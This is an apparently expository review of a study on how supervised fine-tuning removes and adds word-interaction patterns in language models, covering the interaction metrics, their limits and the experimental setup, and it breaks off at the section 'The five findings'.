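# Early denoising and later overfitting in supervised fine-tuning of language models, and what they imply for dataset size

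## Supervised fine-tuning and the claim in question

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on example prompts and responses. It is the usual way to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or does a particular job, such as sorting comments by the emotion they express. Developers now often use hundreds of thousands or even millions of examples. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these examples may be unnecessary, because the useful part of SFT ends very early. Their argument involves several quantities that are easy to confuse (training time, number of examples, loss and quality of answers), so the definitions come first.

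### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, so that the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the pretraining loss is

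$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before $x_t$. Training lowers the average of this sum over the whole collection.

A pretrained model, called a base model, only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a page of quiz questions could. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris. Presumably the model had already learned this fact in pretraining, and SFT changed how the model uses it.

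SFT keeps the pretraining loss but changes which tokens count. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The prompt appears only to the right of the bar. The model receives it as input, but the loss does not depend on how well the model predicts it. Practitioners call this masking the prompt, and they do it because the model should learn to write answers and does not need to predict what users will ask. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, about 1.02, or 0.34 per token. Training on that example raises the three probabilities.

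Masking prompt tokens is a convention, and not always the best choice. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) included prompt tokens in the loss and got better models in many settings, especially when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that a low to moderate weight on prompt tokens worked best across five language models. Zhang and colleagues followed the convention and computed the loss only on response tokens.

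Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open family of models, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 130 times the 45 billion used in all of post-training, which includes reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, is also typically ten to a hundred times smaller in SFT than in pretraining, according to Lambert.

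### Steps, epochs and distinct examples

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out in which direction a small change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. The number of distinct examples is the number of different prompt-response pairs in the set, however often each is repeated. These quantities obey an identity:

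$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{distinct examples}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, Ji, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7.1-billion-parameter model on 200,000 instruction examples for 2 epochs with a batch size of 64. That makes 200,000 × 2 ÷ 64 = 6,250 steps.

A step count alone therefore doesn't determine the number of distinct examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) deliberately compares runs with the same number of steps but different numbers of distinct examples. With a batch size of one, 51,200 steps can be one epoch over 51,200 examples or 128 epochs over 400. It is more common, and easier to miss, for the number of steps to grow with the dataset. When Ji and colleagues went from 200,000 examples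 to 2 million, they kept the epochs and batch size the same, so the number of steps also grew tenfold. A gain from the larger dataset could come from the extra variety, the extra training, or both.

The amount of text in a step also varies. To save computing time, developers often pack several examples into one long sequence, and the "samples" in their reports are then packed sequences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the model of that name, describes a first SFT stage of 204,800 packed sequences in batches of 64, or 3,200 steps. Each sequence was 294,912 tokens long, so one step covered up to 19 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues also used batches of 64, but their batches contained single examples, with prompts built from Reddit comments in most runs, so a thousand steps is a very different amount of training in the two cases.

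The number of epochs varies just as widely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another model report, found that its SFT model performed best after about 1.5 epochs. Zhang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs.

Updating every parameter takes a great deal of memory, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The model multiplies by $W + BA$ instead of a $d \times d$ weight matrix $W$, where $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a rank $r$ of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA in all their fine-tuning, with rank 8 as the default, so their findings apply primarily to these restricted updates.

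### Two ways to score a fine-tuned model

Validation loss is the SFT loss computed on examples held out from training. It is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the response tokens in those examples. Task performance is how well the model's own answers score, as measured by accuracy, pass rate or a judge's assessment.

Kopiczko and colleagues measured both validation loss, on 1,000 held-out examples, and task performance. The tasks included problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Every model tried each problem 16 times, and accuracy was the share of correct answers. Many requests have no single right answer, so a person or a program has to grade the responses. Ji and colleagues used ChatGPT, with scores from 0 to 1.

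Validation loss and task performance measure different things. Validation loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference response, given the reference tokens before it. It penalizes any departure from the reference wording, even where another wording would be just as good. When the model generates a response, it builds on its own earlier tokens instead, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the answer, but an odd phrase does not lower the task score if the result is right. One measure can therefore get worse while the other does not. Kopiczko and colleagues report that validation loss kept rising while benchmark scores levelled off rather than falling.

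### The expectation that more data helps

The claim in question is that more fine-tuning data reliably improves a model. Much of its appeal comes from pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss of large models on held-out text falls in proportion to $D^{-0.095}$, where $D$ is the dataset size, so doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still describes this power law as holding over many orders of magnitude. Early results from instruction tuning seemed to support the claim too. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), researchers fine-tuned a model on one to seven clusters of tasks and tested it on kinds of task they had left out. Scores rose with almost every added cluster and showed no sign of saturating. Neither result quite establishes the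 claim, since the first concerns loss in pretraining and the second added new kinds of task along with new examples. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that early researchers nonetheless applied the lesson of pretraining to instruction data, and that later work disagreed on whether it holds there.

Practice has mostly followed the expectation. Lambert puts the SFT stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, at about 10,000 examples, and that of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, at about a million. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 examples in the open instruction set made for Olmo 3. But Lambert thinks around a million prompts are enough for an excellent model, and that beyond this more data can still help but "returns diminish quickly". Anyone who holds this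 view already accepts that returns diminish, so the remaining dispute is about how early they do so and for which tasks.

### The claim of May 2026

Zhang and colleagues try to explain why findings about SFT conflict. Some studies find it essential for making models follow instructions, while others find that it overfits to the training data and can make the model worse. The proposed explanation has three parts.

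1. The useful stage of SFT is very brief. Early on, for example within the first 1,000 steps, training removes many noise-like patterns from the model, and it rarely adds reliable new ones.
2. After this denoising stage comes overfitting. Further training mainly introduces new noise-like patterns.
3. Large SFT datasets may therefore add little.

Zhang and colleagues make their claim about datasets in a stronger and a weaker form. In their conclusion, they write that collecting SFT data on a large scale "may offer limited additional value". Elsewhere they say only that their results challenge the assumption that longer training or larger datasets are *always* beneficial. A single counterexample is enough to support this weaker claim, and hardly anyone who expects diminishing returns would object to it. The stronger claim is the one worth testing, because it would change how developers spend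 their money.

One part of the claim can be true while another is false. The useful stage could be brief and later training still harmless, if the later changes made no difference to the model's answers. The harm from later training could come entirely from repeating the same examples, in which case fresh examples would prevent it and the overfitting would be a reason to use a larger dataset. And large datasets could add little even if the useful stage were long, for instance because pretraining had already supplied nearly everything the task requires.

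Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. Showing that the useful stage is brief requires measuring the same model repeatedly during training, and giving some reason to think that the patterns it loses were noise and that losing them helps. Showing overfitting requires scores on new material, taken at the end of the denoising stage and again later. Testing the statement about dataset size requires comparing models trained on different numbers of distinct examples, ideally with the same number of steps in at least some of the runs. Zhang and colleagues followed models through training on fixed datasets, which bears directly on the brief stage and the overfitting, but the conclusion about dataset size is an inference from those two parts.

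In the denoising stage described by Zhang and colleagues, the noise is inside the model, and the training set is left unchanged. "Denoising" can also mean cleaning the data by removing wrong labels or broken examples before training starts. For example, the data preparation described in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* removed about 208,000 of the Olmo 3 examples because their content was missing or invalid.

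The term "denoising" is also used for diffusion models, which learn by restoring deliberately corrupted data. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), the corruption hides tokens in both the prompt and the response, and the model is trained only to fill them in. Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary next-token predictors, trained with the SFT loss given above, which has no term for noise. Early in training, these models lose many interactions, which are numerical effects on the output that the researchers attribute to a set of input words jointly rather than to any single word. The researchers judged the lost interactions to be noise after measuring them, because their effects mostly cancel out, they tend to involve many words, and they seldom appear in other models.

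## How interactions between words are measured

Zhang and colleagues measure interactions from a model's outputs rather than its weights. They blank out words in a prompt, record how the model's confidence in the correct answer changes, and calculate from these changes how much each combination of words contributed. The method comes from earlier papers by the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

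### Scoring masked prompts

The first step turns the model's confidence into a single number. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{1 - p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Each term in the formula is the log-odds of one token. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 has about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the contributions of different words can add up to any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The formula sums over every token in a response, but Zhang and colleagues use only the first.

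Next, the researchers choose $n$ words of the prompt and mask them in every possible combination. To mask a word, they replace its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input, with a fixed baseline vector that is supposed to contain no information. The notation $x_T$ means the prompt with the chosen words in the set $T$ intact and the other chosen words masked. Each chosen word is either intact or masked, so there are $2^n$ versions of the prompt, and the model has to score each one. Ten words give 1,024 versions.

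### Joint effects

Suppose the score is 0 with two words $a$ and $b$ both masked, 0.2 with only $a$ present, 0.1 with only $b$ present, and 0.9 with both. If the words acted separately, the score with both would be 0.3. The remaining 0.6 is their joint effect:

$$0.9 - 0.2 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.6.$$

For a set $S$ of any size, the formula is an alternating sum over all its subsets:

$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T).$$

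The interaction between three words is the score with all three present, minus the three scores with two present, plus the three scores with one present, minus the score with none. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 to calculate what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of the smaller coalitions inside it. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (deep neural networks), illustrate it with the phrase "raining cats and dogs". The meaning "heavy rain" appears only when all four words are present, so the relation between them is an AND.

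Other words can stand in for each other. In a review that calls a film boring and disappointing, either word is enough to signal a negative opinion. For such cases there is an OR formula, which starts from the full prompt and takes words away:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_{N \setminus T}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all chosen words. An AND interaction contributes its effect when all its words are present, and an OR interaction contributes when at least one is.

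Any set of scores can be described entirely with ANDs, entirely with ORs, or with a mixture, so the method needs a rule for choosing. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) proposed taking the most concise description. The extraction program divides each score into two parts,

$$v_{\text{and}}(x_T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(x_T) + s_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(x_T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(x_T) - s_T,$$

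applies the AND formula to the first part and the OR formula to the second, and adjusts the numbers $s_T$ until the sum of the absolute values of all effects is as small as possible. This kind of penalty tends to push most effects to zero.

The two-word example already shows a difficulty with this rule. Here are three descriptions of the same four scores:

| Effect | AND only | OR only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
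| $a$ by itself | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| $b$ by itself | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| $a$ AND $b$ | 0.6 | none | 0.7 |
| $a$ OR $b$ | none | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

All three descriptions reproduce the scores exactly. The rule excludes the OR-only description but leaves the other two tied, because they have the same total. Those two differ in how they describe the interactions between the words.

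Finally, the researchers keep only the salient interactions, those with an absolute effect above a threshold $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues do not state the value they used. Chen and colleagues set it at 5% of the largest effect, while *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 3% of the average gap between the scores of unmasked and fully masked inputs. The choice matters when comparing a model before and after training. Because the formulas are linear, doubling every score would double every effect. A threshold tied to the largest effect would also double, so the same interactions would remain salient, whereas a fixed threshold would admit new ones merely because the model had become more confident.

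### Order, generalizability and cancellation

The order of an interaction is the number of words in its set. In the example, the joint effect of 0.6 has order 2. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count orders 1 to 3 as low and higher orders as high. The group regards low-order interactions as more reliable. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that networks that generalize well learn simple interactions faster and encode fewer complex ones.

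Two ratios describe the quality of a whole set of interactions. Both weight each interaction by the size of its effect $I_S$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_S |I_S|\, G_S}{\sum_S |I_S|}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\left|\sum_S I_S\right|}{\sum_S |I_S|}.$$

The first, $\gamma$, is the share of generalizable interactions. $G_S$ is 1 if a second model, called the baseline, has a salient interaction of the same type between the same words and with the same sign, and 0 otherwise. For example, a model might have three interactions with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. If the baseline shares the first, has the second with the opposite sign and lacks the third, then $\gamma$ is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 60%. "Generalizable" here means "found in another model" rather than the usual "works on new inputs".

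For the baseline, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a different architecture on the same data. On their legal dataset, the two models were the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both presumably learned from much the same pretraining text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. On a third dataset, of general instructions, they fine-tuned only one model, so they could not calculate $\gamma$ for it.

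The second ratio, $\rho$, is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. For effects of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3, the sum is 0.1 and the absolute values add up to 1.5, so $\rho$ is about 7%. For 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, $\rho$ is 0.8 ÷ 1.0, or 80%. Zhang and colleagues treat a value near zero as a sign of noise, because the interactions then contribute little to the prediction.

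But meaningful effects can cancel too. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, and gives −1 for "bad" alone, 0 for "not" alone, and 0 for "not bad". The effect of "bad" is −1 and the joint effect of the two words is +1. These cancel, so $\rho$ is zero, even though the model's score reflects the negation sensibly.

Treating cancelling effects as harmful has another problem. Every interaction is active on the unmasked prompt, so effects that cancel completely together add nothing to the score. If training removed only these effects, the model would answer that prompt as before, and only its scores on masked versions would change. Removing them can improve answers only if the same combinations of words also influence the model on other real prompts, where some of the words are missing. That is plausible, but $\rho$ doesn't measure whether this happens.

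### Do interactions show how a model works?

Zhang and colleagues call interactions a faithful representation of a model's inference patterns. Part of their case is that the effects reproduce the model's score on every masked version of the prompt. For AND interactions alone, this means

$$v(x_S) = v(x_\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I_{\text{and}}(T) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N.$$

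The proof is short. Replace each effect on the right by its definition and count how often a given score $v(x_L)$ occurs. It occurs once for every set $T$ that contains $L$ and lies within $S$, with alternating signs. If $S$ has $d$ more words than $L$, the total coefficient is

$$\sum_{m=0}^{d} \binom{d}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^d = 0,$$

so everything drops out except the term with $L = S$. The proof never mentions a language model. One could fill a table of 1,024 rows with dice rolls, and the interactions calculated from it would match the table perfectly. An exact match therefore can't be evidence that a model uses the patterns in question. When Zhang and colleagues plot the matching errors for several models and find them close to zero, they confirm that the calculation works and that whatever it leaves out is small.

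*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that a function splits into pure interaction terms in exactly one way. This uniqueness is a reason to treat AND interactions as the natural description of a function. The reason no longer applies when OR interactions are included, because there are then about twice as many effects as scores, and many combinations of effects fit the same scores.

The developers concede much of this. Chen and colleagues write that matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. In their paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues criticize other explanation methods because a simple substitute model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. The developers reply that interactions have additional properties, above all sparsity and transfer, that an arbitrary function would lack.

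**Sparsity.** A table of dice rolls would need nearly all of its 1,024 effects, whereas language models seem to need few. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that this has to happen under three conditions:

1. No interaction involves more than $M$ words, where $M$ is less than $n$.
2. The average score never falls as more words become visible. Let $\bar{u}^{(m)}$ be the average of $v(x_T) - v(x_\emptyset)$ over all sets of $m$ visible words. Then $\bar{u}^{(m')} \le \bar{u}^{(m)}$ whenever $m' \le m$.
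3. The average does not collapse when words are masked: $\bar{u}^{(m')} \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar{u}^{(m)}$ for some constant $p > 0$. With $p = 1$, half the words must produce at least half the average gain.

The number of salient interactions of order $k$ then has an upper bound that grows roughly as $n^{p+\delta} / (\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|)$. Here $\delta$ is a correction term from the proof, and $|\eta^{(k)}|$ is the uncancelled share of effects at order $k$, which is $\rho$ computed for that order alone.

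The conditions are fairly realistic. The researchers tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5. To compare their results with the theoretical bound, they set $M$ to 9, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words. On average, they found about 30 to 50 salient interactions out of 1,024, well below the bound of roughly 200 to 300.

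Sparsity is informative because most functions don't have it. It shows that the model's score responds to masking in a fairly simple way, but not how the model computes the score, because the interactions depend only on outputs. Two models with quite different internal workings but the same scores on all 1,024 prompts would have the same interactions. The theorem's bound also becomes very large when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, because $|\eta^{(k)}|$ is then close to zero. Zhang and colleagues report near-complete cancellation for the interactions that fine-tuning removes, so the theorem is weakest for the interactions that matter most to the fine-tuning study.

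A pattern that recurs across inputs and in separately trained models is less likely to be an accident of one calculation. The group reports both kinds of recurrence, and Chen and colleagues found that low-order interactions recur across models more often than high-order ones.

However, the same paper contains the most damaging test of the method. Chen and colleagues ran the sparsity-seeking extraction twice on the same model (BERT, an older language model) and the same sentence, changing only the random starting values of the split, and compared the 100 strongest interactions from each run. The overlap was 11% for AND and 16% for OR interactions in the smaller version of BERT, and 18% and 21% in the larger. With ten words there are 1,024 possible sets, so two random selections of 100 would overlap by about 10%. Agreement may well be better among the few strongest interactions, since a list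 of 100 probably includes many weak ones. Still, a comparison between two models, or two stages of training, can show a difference that comes only from the split.

Their remedy is to extract interactions from two models jointly, with a penalty that favours interactions the models share. On one sentence, this raised the number of shared interactions among the strongest 50 from 16 to 25. In September 2026, Li and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the fine-tuning study, adopted joint extraction to compare a network before and after pruning (deleting some of its parameters), because the sensitivity of the split makes such comparisons unstable. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe for fine-tuning handles one model at a time, so some of the interactions they count as removed, newly emerged or absent from the baseline may be products of the extraction. Joint extraction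 is also biased, because its penalty tends to increase the number of shared interactions it finds.

### Why high orders are fragile

An interaction of order $k$ is a sum of $2^k$ scores with plus and minus signs. Suppose each score contains an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The signs don't matter for the variance, so the errors add up to a variance of $2^k \sigma^2$, and the standard deviation of the effect is

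$$\sqrt{2^k \sigma^2} = 2^{k/2}\sigma.$$

The error is $2\sigma$ at order 2 and $32\sigma$ at order 10. If the scores have an error of $\sigma = 0.02$, the uncertainty is 0.04 for an effect of order 2 and 0.64 for one of order 10, which is more than the whole joint effect in the two-word example. Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input can have such errors, in the form of small irregularities in its scores unrelated to what the words mean.

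These amplified errors would look much like the noise described by Zhang and colleagues. They would be largest at high orders and would rarely recur in another model, which has its own irregularities. They would also mostly cancel, because all the effects together must add up to the difference between the unmasked and fully masked scores, and that difference has an error of only about $1.4\sigma$. A slightly uneven output could produce all three properties, so they are not independent reasons to think that a model contains harmful patterns.

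To limit the problem, the extraction program may adjust every score slightly before calculating the effects. It chooses the adjustments and the split together, again to minimize the sum of absolute effects. Zhang and colleagues cap each adjustment at 1% of the gap between the unmasked and the fully masked score, while Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues allow 2%. This should remove many spurious interactions, but high-order effects are sensitive to even these small adjustments. In a description with ANDs only, adjusting each of 1,024 scores by 1% of the gap could change an effect of order 10 by up to ten times the gap.

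The fragility of high-order interactions also complicates the evidence that low-order interactions matter most. When Li and colleagues pruned image classifiers step by step, high-order interactions disappeared first, and accuracy hardly changed until low-order interactions began to disappear too. This fits the view that accuracy depends on low-order interactions, but it would also be expected from the arithmetic, because a small disturbance to the outputs disrupts high-order effects long before it changes many answers.

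Researchers outside the group have noticed the same weakness. *SPEX* (2025), which presents a method for explaining language models on long inputs, warns that the transform used to compute AND interactions can amplify small noisy variations, "which limits practicality". It instead fits a Fourier description of the model's outputs, in which small errors stay small, and then derives AND interactions from that description.

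Outside work gives more support to sparsity. *Learning to Understand* (2024) assumes that few interactions matter and that these involve few words or features, and checks this on models for diagnosing breast cancer. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cites theoretical and empirical studies that find a similar structure in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These works appeared before the fine-tuning study, so they support parts of the measure but not the practice of following interactions through training.

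### Practical limits

The number of masked prompts doubles with every additional word, so twenty words require more than a million. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse only a sample of words from each prompt. They follow the procedure of Chen and colleagues, who picked about ten meaningful words at random and left the rest of the text in place. Chen and colleagues point out that the result then describes only the logic among the selected words. Zhang and colleagues argue that fewer than ten text segments are often enough because models attend to few of them. Each input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average.

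Because the other words stay in place, the measured order of an interaction is the number of sampled words in the pattern. If a pattern involves twelve words and only two of them are in the sample, it is measured as an interaction of order 2. A "simple" interaction may therefore depend on much more of the prompt.

Measuring only the first response token is a bigger limitation for some tasks than for others. When the response is a one-word emotion label, the first token contains most or all of the answer. Responses in the legal and general-instruction datasets are longer, and the first token may only begin a sentence, so the measurement would miss a pattern that affects later reasoning or the conclusion.

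Results also depend on the mask. Chen and colleagues used the embedding of a special token, and Zhang and colleagues used a vector meant to represent the absence of information. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) describes the usual choice as a variable's average value over many samples. In the two-word example, if a different mask raised the score for the fully masked prompt from 0 to 0.2 and didn't change the other scores, the joint effect would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. With any mask, 1,023 of the 1,024 prompts are artificial, and fine-tuning may change how a model responds to masked words without changing its answers to ordinary text.

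## The experiment that found an early denoising stage

Researchers can track interactions through training by calculating them at several saved checkpoints. The Shanghai group first did this in 2024, with small networks that started from random parameters. Those studies introduced the two-phase description of training, in terms of noise and overfitting, that Zhang and colleagues later applied to fine-tuning.

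### Two phases in networks trained from scratch

In May 2024, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* reported the same sequence of events in seven networks trained on six datasets. Most of the networks classified images, but one judged the sentiment of film reviews and another recognized three-dimensional objects. For each input, the researchers picked ten parts (image patches, words or clusters of points), calculated the interactions among them, and added up the strength of the salient ones at each order.

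Before training, most of the strength was at medium orders. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because if every effect is a random number of the same typical size, the total strength at order $k$ is proportional to the number of possible sets of $k$ parts, $\binom{n}{k}$. With ten parts, there are 10 sets of one, 252 sets of five and a single set of ten. In the first phase of training, the medium- and high-order interactions weakened and the low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of gradually higher order.

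The researchers set the start of the second phase at the epoch when the gap between training loss and test loss began to widen, so its timing is partly a matter of definition. They found that most networks encoded only the simplest interactions just before that epoch, and more complex ones afterwards.

A network can improve even as the gap between its training and test loss widens. If the training loss falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while the test loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, but the network predicts new examples better. Something like this happened here, since test accuracy kept rising in the second phase. Ren and colleagues, who studied the same kinds of network, write that useful and overfitted features develop at the same time.

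An experiment with wrong labels gives more direct evidence that high-order interactions are linked to memorizing. The researchers mislabelled 0.17% of the training images, and a network can learn a wrong label only by memorizing its image. The networks used interactions of much higher order for these images than for the correctly labelled ones. So memorizing an exception takes complex interactions. This doesn't show that complex interactions are usually memorized exceptions, because an unusual but correctly labelled image might need them too.

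### Why simple interactions come first

In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues explain the two phases mathematically. They treat training as a gradual reduction of noise in the parameters. Noise in a network's output makes high-order interactions unreliable, because the variance of an interaction's effect doubles with each input added to it. They work out which effects would give the smallest squared error while that noise is present.

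The idea is easiest to see with one interaction of order $k$ by itself. Let $w^*$ be its effect in the finished network and $w$ its effect at some earlier time. The quantity to minimize is

$$2^{-k}(w^* - w)^2 + 2^k \sigma^2 w^2.$$

The first term is the cost of having the wrong effect, which matters only for the fraction $2^{-k}$ of masked inputs in which all $k$ parts are visible. The second term is the cost of the noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

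$$\hat{w} = \frac{w^*}{1 + 4^k \sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, an interaction of order 2 has 86% of its final strength and one of order 5 has 9%. When $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.0001, these figures rise to nearly 100% and 91%. So as the noise declines, simple interactions approach their final strength before complex ones. Ren and colleagues solve for all interactions together, which is more complicated but gives the same ordering.

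The predicted distributions matched those in real networks well, but Ren and colleagues took the final effects $w^*$ from the fully trained network and chose the value of $\sigma^2$ that gave the best match at each epoch. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how $\sigma^2$ depends on training time. They had also randomized 1% of the labels in two image datasets and 5% in a third to make overfitting easier to see. The theory accounts for the rising order of the interactions but can't predict when the second phase will start.

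It also doesn't distinguish useful complex interactions from harmful ones. Late appearance isn't evidence of overfitting, because the final effects are whatever the network ends up with, and a complex pattern that the task requires would also appear late.

The explanation of the first phase is even harder to apply to fine-tuning. In a new network, the early interactions are meaningless because they come from random parameters. SFT starts from pretrained parameters, and LoRA normally starts with its added matrix product $BA$ at zero, which leaves the model unchanged. Any noise that SFT removes must have another source, and Zhang and colleagues don't offer a theory of what it is.

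Two further studies by the group came between the theory and the fine-tuning experiment. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, found that the interactions a network learns late in training are mostly of medium order, much like those in an untrained network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, divided training into three phases instead of two. In the middle phase, a network learns increasingly complex interactions while its test loss falls more and more slowly. They use the term "overfitting" only for the third phase, when they say the test loss may rise. In the fine-tuning study, the group returned to two stages and called everything after the first "overfitting". According to the three-phase account, some of that later training could still be useful.

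### Seven fine-tuning runs

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on three datasets, in seven combinations of model and dataset. GoEmotions contains about 58,000 Reddit comments, labelled with emotions from a set of 27 or as neutral. Unilaw-R1-Data consists of legal questions with objective answers, for training models to reason about law. Databricks-Dolly-15k has more than 15,000 instructions and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks for tasks such as brainstorming, summarizing and answering questions.

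| Dataset | Fine-tuned model | Comparison model for $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| GoEmotions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| GoEmotions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| GoEmotions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
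| Databricks-Dolly-15k | Gemma-3-4B-it | none |

The developers of all five models had already trained them to follow instructions, as the names indicate, so the experiment concerns further fine-tuning of a finished assistant. Very large SFT datasets, such as those for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, mostly serve to turn a base model into an assistant. A base model presumably has more to learn from SFT, so a finding that SFT rarely adds reliable patterns to an assistant may not apply to it.

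The training settings were the same throughout, apart from dataset size. Zhang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs in batches of 64 examples, using LoRA with a default rank of 8 on all eligible linear layers. The learning rate rose to a peak of $10^{-4}$ over the first tenth of the steps and then declined along a cosine curve.

With this gradual start, the learning rate was still below half its peak at step 1,000 if training on GoEmotions used all 58,000 comments. In that case, 30 epochs took about 27,000 steps, and the learning rate rose until about step 2,700. A faster or slower start would probably change when the denoising stage ended, so the figure of 1,000 steps applies to this schedule, not to SFT in general. Zhang and colleagues don't report varying the learning rate, the schedule or the batch size.

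### Removed, preserved and newly emerged interactions

At each checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues compare the salient interactions with those the model had before fine-tuning. Let $\Omega_t$ be the set of salient interactions after $t$ steps, with $\Omega_0$ as the set at the start. The three categories are

$$R_t = \Omega_0 \setminus \Omega_t, \qquad P_t = P_{t-1} \cap \Omega_t, \qquad E_t = \Omega_t \setminus P_t.$$

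Removed interactions ($R_t$) were present at the start and are absent now. Preserved interactions ($P_t$) were present at the start and at every checkpoint since. Newly emerged interactions ($E_t$) are all the others that are present now. A small example with six interactions, A to F, shows how the categories behave:

| | Before SFT | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient | A, B, C, D | A, B, E | A, C, E, F |
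| Removed | none | C, D | B, D |
| Preserved | A, B, C, D | A, B | A |
| Newly emerged | none | E | C, E, F |

Interaction C was in the original model, disappeared and came back. At checkpoint 2 it counts as newly emerged, although fine-tuning didn't teach it to the model. The number of removed interactions is two at both checkpoints, even though B disappeared and C returned between them. The preserved set can never grow.

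### The five findings

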